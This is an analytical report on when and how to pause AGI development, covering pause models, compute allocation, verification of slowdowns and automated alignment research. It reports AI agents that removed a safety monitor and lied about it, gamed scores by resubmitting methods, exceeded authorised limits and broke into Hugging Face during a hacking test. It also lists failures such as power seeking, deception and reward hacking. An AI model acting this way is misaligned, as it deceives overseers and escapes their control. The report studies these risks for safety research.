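The pace of safety research will probably vary. Before artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do any mental work people can) exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and hope their methods will also work on AGI. Once it exists, they can examine the actual system and use it to help with the work. Bostrom therefore assumes very rapid progress for some weeks or months after AGI becomes possible, fast progress for about another year, progress at the pre-AGI pace for a few years, and very slow progress after that.

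With these assumptions, the best plan is usually to pause for some months or a few years between building AGI and deploying it widely, which Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It can even be worth speeding up development to reach the productive period sooner.

Suppose a company is four months ahead of its rivals and can pause only until they catch up. If it pauses early, when *k* is 0.5, a 20% risk falls to about 17%. If it pauses during a burst of progress in which *k* is 2, the risk falls to about 10%. The case for waiting until the end is strong if this burst happens, but both the burst and *k* are plausible guesses about future research. A company that hurries towards AGI expecting a burst that never comes will have lost time for research and will have a dangerous system.

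The company could use tests to decide how long to pause. In one version of the model, researchers don't know the system's true risk and test it each time their work has reduced that risk by a fifth. The system fails with a probability equal to its risk at that moment. A single pass hardly distinguishes a system with a 10% risk from one with a 20% risk, because the first passes 90% of the time and the second 80%. Repeated failures do identify very dangerous systems. The best plan is then a rule for when to launch and when to keep working, instead of a fixed date. Bostrom notes that testing helps only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

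Bostrom also lists many ways for a pause to backfire. If it comes too early and nothing bad happens, people may refuse to pause later. Work may move to less careful companies or into military programmes. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, making progress sudden and more dangerous once the pause ends. A temporary ban may become permanent. He thinks a leading company that uses up its own lead by pausing avoids many of these problems, but he puts current leads at a few months, far less than most of the delays in the table.

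### Häggström's criticism and Bostrom's replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects mainly that Bostrom leaves out the interests of people who might live in the future. He points out that Bostrom's earlier work, which helped to found longtermism, emphasised that there could be a huge number of them. Leaving them out makes extinction look far less bad. In Bostrom's model, if safety research makes no progress, even a 95% chance of killing everyone is acceptable, because a 5% chance of living 1,400 years gives people an expected 70 years, more than the 40 they would otherwise have.

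The calculation also replaces what people want with an estimate of what would be good for them. Häggström, for example, cares about future generations, but the analysis leaves out that preference even though it is supposed to serve existing people like him. He doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He would want consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone took such a risk, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. The surgery comparison also leaves out the consent that a surgeon normally gets from the patient.

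Häggström also thinks the framing lets Bostrom avoid responsibility, because he can make a case for moving fast and, if anyone objects, say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom does say that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In an online discussion of the paper, he added that he wouldn't argue that this moral view is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more plausible view and thinks each part is worth studying separately. To critics who said that no society should decide this way, he replied that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live.

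That reply is reasonable as a description of governments, but a government can put its citizens first and still care whether anyone comes after them. Even modest concern for later generations can allow a much longer delay. When the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of eight months. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait almost 11 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

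Critics also objected that the main calculation treats superintelligence as the only way to live much longer. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer. He had also meant to analyse the timing with future people included, but left that for later work, which he said might never get done.

### Gan's model of computing power

A company can also give safety research more resources without slowing down. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that divides its computing power among making AI more capable, making it safe and serving customers. The model covers 18 months, from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms the top human experts. At full speed, 50% of the computing power goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%.

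Gan then moves compute from customers to safety research, with customers' losses capped at about two months' worth of the service they would have had over the 18 months.

| Rule | Share of compute for safety | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| One constant share | 14.8% | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | Over a third at first, then falling to 5% | 51.0% |

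None of these rules delays more capable systems. If the probability at full speed is 25% instead, the last rule cuts it to 14%. Spending early helps because knowledge gained then reduces all later danger, and because customers lose less while the models are weaker and the company has fewer chips.

These percentages follow from assumptions about the risks and the productivity of safety research, as Gan acknowledges. The 75% probability of catastrophe comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts and policy proposals about AI. The same example put the probability at 40% if companies had to make a convincing case for safety before going ahead. Gan interprets this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and sets the productivity of research so that such a pause would cut the probability from 75% to 40%.

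In the fitted model, a year of safety work at the original 5% share removes about 64% of all later danger, which corresponds to a *k* of about 1 in the minimal model. The only support for this estimate is a judgement about a different policy. Gan calls the interpretation a modelling choice and says it makes safety research productive. The fall from 75% to 51% therefore depends on the assumption that safety research works, so it can't be used as evidence for that assumption.

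In a rough recalculation with Gan's equations, if safety research is half as productive and the risk at full speed is still 75%, the constant 14.8% share cuts the risk to about 66% instead of 58%. If the research is a tenth as productive, the risk falls only to about 73%, so customers give up the same amount of service for a reduction of about two percentage points.

The main results also assume that the danger ends after 18 months. In a version where it continues, Gan finds a 99% probability of catastrophe under the constant rule. The comparison between sources of compute is more robust, because the customer share at which it becomes better to slow capability research doesn't depend on the full-speed risk. Gan cites Anthropic's accounts, which show that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to things other than paying customers. In the model, it is therefore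 better to take extra safety compute from capability research, which does cause some delay.

Gan advises spending early and Bostrom advises pausing late, but their models differ on when the danger arises. In Bostrom's model all the danger comes at launch, so it makes no difference when researchers learn something as long as it is before then. In Gan's model danger builds up throughout development, so earlier knowledge prevents more harm. Gan also finds that spending late can be better if safety research becomes productive fast enough as AI improves. In the simplest version of the model, its productivity would have to more than triple over the 18 months, which a burst of the kind Bostrom expects might well achieve. The two plans are also closer in time than they sound, because even Gan's early spending starts only when AI can automate coding.

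### Proposals to slow down

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In the July post announcing it, also titled *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction, and say that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop developing new models, while people go on using existing ones. From 2030 the agreement lets AI become as capable as top human experts, but no more capable. Researchers spend 2035 to 2039 completing methods for training honest AI and checking that it is safe, and governments relax the limits from 2040. All AI research is also made public, and dozens of companies are able to catch up with the leaders.

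A ten-year delay is longer than the minimal model supports with the inputs used above. If the initial risk is 20% and each year of waiting brings a 1% loss, the best delay is at most 7.4 years for any value of *k*. But the loss might be smaller under this plan, because people would still have AI as good as top experts. In the scenario, AI does about 85% of all work by 2035. If the loss is 0.5% a year, the best delay is about 14 years when *k* is 0.05 or 0.1, and six years when it is 0.5. A ten-year delay therefore makes sense if the loss from waiting is small and safety research is slow, but someone who expects quick results from that research should want a shorter one.

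The plan also has aims that the model leaves out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, told Axios' *First look* that a delay gives society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems it brings. Some of those problems, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power in a few companies, might get easier with time even if alignment research achieved nothing.

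Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first. According to Gan's summary, Amodei wants to spend the time gained on safety research, so his argument also depends on a forecast of what that research will produce. In August, the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for American regulation, *How to pace the US frontier*. Gan says the group's approach is to set minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect, restrict which models companies may use for research, and cap the risk they may run each month.

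One objection is that the danger is exaggerated. Semafor reports that people who favour faster AI development dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity, but the case for delay doesn't depend on that idea. In the minimal model, with a *k* of 0.5 and a loss of 1% a year from waiting, any initial risk above 2% justifies some delay. Below 2%, the critics are right and the developer should launch.

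The objection that governments won't cooperate is harder to answer. Axios lists a gridlocked Congress, global competition and tension with China among the obstacles. Kokotajlo replied that it is still worth recommending the right policy to people who probably won't listen. That is a fair defence of publishing the plan, but a company or government deciding what to do this year has to multiply the plan's benefit by the chance that anyone adopts it. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) lists further research on whether the plan is feasible and desirable as future work.

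### Checking that others have slowed down

A country that slows down needs to know that its rivals have done the same. Otherwise it delays its own work while someone else launches a dangerous system anyway. In the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies ask for work on tools to pace AI development, including verification tools, which check whether a developer or state keeps an agreed limit. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* that a small group of engineers is already working on technology that could make a slowdown possible.

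What the tools have to do depends on the agreement.

| Agreed limit | What inspectors have to establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The largest data centres stand idle for a few months | That the chips aren't running | Getting access to the sites |
| Nobody trains new models, but existing ones stay in use | That the chips are serving users, not training | Proving it to a rival without revealing secrets |
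| Companies spend a minimum share of compute on safety | What each research project is for | The same work can serve both safety and capability |
| Nobody runs a secret project | That there are no large undeclared stocks of chips | Finding sites that nobody has reported |

An agreement to leave data centres idle needs the least new technology. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres were idle. The *AI 2040* scenario needs more, because people keep using existing models after the 2029 agreement. Cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or using one, according to research Gan cites, but a foreign government would have little reason to trust a rival country's cloud company. Gan also cites work on monitoring chips to enforce rules on large training runs.

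A required minimum share for safety research is harder to check, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more capable. Anthropic has estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety but, as Gan notes, that figure covers one week and depends on best-effort labels. Monitoring chips also wouldn't stop researchers from finding better algorithms, which could let a secret project do with a small number of chips what once took a large data centre.

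The time needed to develop these tools is the main reason to start before any government has agreed to use them. Suppose they take three years, and the United States and China are ready to sign an agreement in 2029. If work starts in 2028 instead of 2026, the tools will be two years late, and until then the two governments will have to trust each other or do without an agreement. The tools could also be needed sooner. By November 2026, Kokotajlo's group was writing that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, looked likely in 2027, two years before the agreement in its own scenario.

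Starting now to build tools for enforcing a delay can have a large expected value even if an agreement to delay is unlikely. In the minimal model with a *k* of 0.5, the best delay lowers the expected loss from 20% to 6.6%, a gain of 13.4 percentage points. Suppose the tools have a 50% chance of working in time, and working tools have a 5% chance of producing an agreement that governments would otherwise have refused. Starting now is then worth about a third of a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley's cautious calculation valued a reduction of 0.1 points in catastrophic risk at $646 billion to Americans alone, so a programme costing a few billion dollars would easily be worth its cost. But if safety research is less productive, with a *k* of 0.05, the best delay in the model is zero and the tools are worth nothing on this account.

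Unreliable tools could also do harm. If inspectors have an even chance of missing a secret project but governments believe they would catch it, a country that keeps the agreement may fall behind without knowing. Bostrom warns that suspicion of cheating could cause a conflict, and that strict enforcement might create a system of control that outlasts its purpose. Governments may also put off a simpler agreement they could check now, such as a short halt with inspectors on site, because they expect better tools.

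The American government's latest response doesn't require anyone to slow down. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised to track what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. Each company is to check its own controls, have outside auditors review them, and have a board committee supervise the outcome. The accord is voluntary, and Gan points out that it sets aside no compute for safety research. But its auditors could start checking how companies divide their compute, which would test some of the methods at home before an international agreement had to rely on them.

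## Continuing AI development on the promise of automated alignment research

AI developers often propose speeding up safety research by having AI systems do it, rather than delaying development to give researchers more time. They argue that more capable AI could work out how to make AI reliable sooner than people could alone, so developing it is part of making AI safe. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic notes that AI models now help build their successors and asks whether they could also speed up alignment research.

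In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute describe how such a plan might work before criticising it. A developer first builds AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) and confirms that they aren't secretly pursuing other goals. People and agents then gather evidence about whether the next, slightly more capable generation is safe. If it is, that generation helps to assess the one after it. People do a smaller share of the work each time, and hand over most of it once the agents are better than people at every part.

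### What the plan needs

The agents have to be useful for alignment research before they become dangerous, people have to be able to check the agents' work, and the developer has to stop if the research fails.

Automated alignment research could be useful and still finish too late, because AI also speeds up the research that makes AI more capable. Suppose alignment needs ten more years of work at human speed, and dangerous systems are four years away. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, alignment takes one year, but the dangerous systems arrive in five months. If AI speeds up alignment research tenfold but only doubles the speed of capability research, the dangerous systems are two years away and alignment is finished in time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in November that AI could help bring fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and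 that progress might then outpace monitoring and safety, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

Checking automated alignment research and being willing to stop are of little use without each other. Suppose, using invented figures, that the research has a 50% chance of succeeding. If it succeeds, the next system has a 2% risk of causing a catastrophe. If it fails, the risk is 30%, unless the developer notices the failure and stops.

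| Chance that the developer notices a failure | Chance that it then stops | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 5.2% |
| 80% | 20% | 13.6% |
| 20% | 90% | 13.3% |
| 0% | Makes no difference | 16.0% |

A developer that checks carefully but rarely stops is barely safer than one that doesn't check. Better research doesn't fully make up for this. If the research had a 75% chance of succeeding, the developer in the second row would still run a 7.8% risk, which is more than the developer in the first row runs when that chance is 50%.

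### OpenAI's pledge of 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

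The pledge was tied to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, so its share of the total would shrink as the company bought more chips. If the total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of it.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never delivered the 20%. The team hardly had the chance to try automated alignment research, so its end doesn't show that the approach can't work. But anyone estimating the approach's chance of success in 2023 would have needed to include the chance that the money and chips wouldn't come.

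### Training away ten known failures

By 2026, AI agents could do some of this research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could reduce ten common faults in other AI models. They also published the study under a narrower title that describes the results better, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

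| Failure | What the faulty model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states what it otherwise treats as false |
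| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given doesn't support |
| Social bias | Writes differently depending on a person's demographic group |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method and write it up. After a monitoring system approved the code, the agent spent about half an hour training a small model with the method and shared the score with the other agents. The rules prohibited using the test questions or copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

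Each failure had three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests with a numerical score. For each benchmark the researchers calculated

*share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)*

If a model's score rises from 0.40 to 0.85 out of 1, the method has closed 0.45 ÷ 0.60, or 75%, of the gap. The researchers combined the results across benchmarks by taking the geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together before taking a root, so a method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third scores zero. They also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

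Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they nearly always helped when Petri, an auditing tool, tested the models in adversarial conversations. These results make it unlikely that the agents had merely trained the models to pass particular tests.

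Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to the plan Bowkis and colleagues describe. They had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which hadn't gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples, which Anthropic calls roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, while Anthropic's procedure must address many problems the audit leaves out. Chen and colleagues say the result doesn't directly apply to overall alignment.

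### The comparison with 28 researchers

The study also compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

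Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents produced about 150 scored methods per failure. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates the agents' success, another case of the optimizer's curse. If all 150 methods were equally good and the errors in their scores followed a bell curve, the highest score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. The methods differed in quality, so the exaggeration is probably smaller. Chen and colleagues also note that researchers at leading AI companies might have had more time, resources and incentive to find good ideas.

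Anthropic's summary makes the difference look larger than it was. It reports that automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%, but the first figure is for the agents' best methods, averaged over several runs, while the second is the average of six human proposals. Claude's best method performed 20% better than the best human proposal, according to the same summary.

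The agents compare better on cost. Each costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the training hardware. The study paid people $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours. People might well have beaten the agents if they had also had 150 attempts, but those attempts would have cost far more.

Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference in 30 runs. But every run began with a review of the published research, so this doesn't show that the agents could do without human ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one published technique, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. People had also chosen the failures and built the benchmarks.

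### Research without a score to improve

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had no score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how far people can control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was about how to detect when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and further computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

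Both authors rejected the agents' papers, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments. They had also started with hypotheses much like the authors' own, but dropped the promising ones after small, weak tests. The personas agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring and settled on an approach after five. Both agents used less than half their budget for model use. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats to their papers instead of changing the research.

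The study covers only two papers. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, led to nearly all the same mistakes.

Neither study provides much evidence about more capable systems. The successes could continue while the problems are measurable and then stop, or the weaknesses in judgement could disappear in a later model. Pachocki says that a newer OpenAI model has begun to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), so the agents' limits in mid-2026 may not last. But people can check a mathematical proof line by line, and they have no such procedure for checking whether an experiment on today's models is informative about future ones.

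### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that the company had shelved the release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gave Astra as an example of a model held back because the company needed more time to meet its safety standards.

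The decision shows that a leading developer had not solved this problem in one of its most capable models, despite strong commercial reasons to do so. It also shows that tests can catch some failures and that a company will sometimes act on the results. It is weak evidence about automated alignment research, because OpenAI may have relied on people for most of the alignment work on that model. It also does not show how many failures the tests missed.

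Postponing a release also leaves the model inside the company, where it can still do damage. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. None of them was running in a public product.

### Failures that no benchmark measures

Success on the ten failures may not carry over to the failures that matter most. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish tasks with clear criteria for success, such as writing code for an experiment, from "fuzzy" ones on which experts can reasonably disagree. People can easily judge some fuzzy tasks, such as whether a picture contains a bus, but make systematic errors on others. Bowkis and colleagues put much of alignment research in this last group, because nobody can safely give a powerful AI system the chance to cause a catastrophe and see whether it does. Researchers have to measure something else,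 such as honesty in a test, and decide how much it reveals about that risk.

Recent incidents support this objection. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model built for long tasks after limited internal use revealed failures that existing tests had missed. In a September assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

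Defenders can reply that each discovered failure becomes a new benchmark. Before it restored limited access, OpenAI built new tests from the failures it had seen, and Anthropic added a hacking exercise that has no permitted solution. Once such a test exists, agents like those in Chen and colleagues' study can start working on the problem. This is a good reply for failures that show up early and do limited damage, but not for a failure that first appears when a system is powerful enough to do irreparable harm. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict new failures from those of earlier generations, but nobody has shown that this works.

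Bowkis and colleagues also argue that errors in AI-produced research will be harder to find than errors in human research. Training rewards an AI system for work that reviewers approve of, so it mostly removes the mistakes that reviewers would notice. Suppose a body of research contains 100 errors, and reviewers would find 90 of them. Training removes 80 of those 90 but only two of the ten hidden ones, which leaves 18 errors, eight of them hidden. The research has improved, but reviewers now find only 56% of the errors instead of 90%, so anyone who trusts the old rate will be overconfident. If AI systems also produce ten times as much research, there will be 80 hidden errors instead of the original ten.

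Agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent writes a test for hidden goals and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test what the researchers are looking for.

Human research also contains undetected errors, and a developer that rejects AI research still has to rely on something. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but say that scientists usually correct errors through repeated attempts. A developer that wrongly concludes that a very powerful system is safe might not get another attempt. They want researchers to find ways of training agents to do hard-to-judge tasks well, for example by breaking the tasks into parts that people can judge. They say progress on this has been minimal so far.

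### A system that vouches for its successor

In the plan, each generation of AI helps to assess the next. If one assessment wrongly approves an unsafe system, that system will help to decide whether its successor is safe, which can undermine all the later assessments. Suppose each assessment has a 5% chance of making this mistake if all the earlier ones were right. Over ten generations, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 40%.

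Favourable evidence may also be weaker than it looks if the same kind of AI produced all of it. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and three tests each miss an unsafe system 10% of the time but never fail a safe one. If the tests are independent and the system passes all three, the chance that it is unsafe falls to one in 4,000. If the tests share a flaw and always miss the same systems, the chance falls only to one in 41. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when AIs do the research, because copies of one model have the same training and blind spots.

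There is already reason to doubt that AI systems always report honestly on safety work. In October, OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on GPT-6 Astra had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA. In Chen and colleagues' study, a review found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score. None of the methods reported as best came from cheating. However, the reviewers could read the agents' written reasoning, and Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Using many agents together may add to the problem. A study summarised on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

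Defenders of the plan answer that each step can be small. A developer can take a model it has good reason to trust, use it to assess one only slightly more capable, and have people review the evidence. Judging research may also be easier than producing it. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents' own reviewer never recommended accepting their papers and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. That is encouraging, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Errors can also still pass from one model to the next when the steps are small, although people have more chances to notice them.

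### What developers have promised to do if the research fails

If people can't be confident of catching every error, the developer's willingness to stop matters more. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have as its models become more capable. Earlier versions committed it to pause development if adequate safeguards weren't ready. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge and relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports instead. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

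A serious argument for this condition is that if one careful company stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead. But Bostrom estimates that current leads are only a few months, so the condition may rarely be met. If several companies adopt the same policy, each can also point to the others as its reason to continue. People who support continued development because they expect Anthropic to stop if alignment research fails can no longer cite this policy as evidence.

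In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run to gather more evidence of alignment, and restarted that run on 28 August. The pause followed the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that the new Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). New monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. OpenAI accepted these delays and the extra computing cost, but it acted after an incident and decided for itself what evidence was enough to resume.

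In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more formal process, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind the aviation and nuclear industries use, but OpenAI calls that standard aspirational. 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives further details. Someone outside the team that wrote the case would write a dissenting report, and several senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would each have a veto. Training would pause automatically if staff didn't respond to a priority alert in time.

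By 18 November, OpenAI had said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release. The automatic pause is probably the most valuable part of the September proposal, because nobody has to make an unpopular decision under pressure. The rest depends on people inside the company that benefits from continuing, who could respond to a missed forecast by revising it, as happened with the waste confidence findings for nuclear reactors. A safety case that relies heavily on AI-produced research could also contain the hidden errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe, and whoever writes the dissenting report would have to find them.

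Pachocki went further on 22 November, proposing that developers agree to limit how capable their models become until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). In a logarithmic form of the measure, GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on OpenAI's own data. The company's models now score below 0.8, and it expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7. Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses, including that companies use different test data and that letting a model reason for longer makes it more capable without changing its perplexity.

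Such limits would reverse the argument for continuing, because developers would have to produce the safety technology before building the more capable system and couldn't count on that system to invent it. The limits would also reduce the moral hazard of leaving problems for a future model to solve. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, also supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed to Pachocki's proposal. His example of a milestone, a successor to the present method of monitoring a model's written reasoning, has also not been built. To make the limits binding, developers would have to define the milestone precisely and let someone outside the companies decide whether they had reached it.
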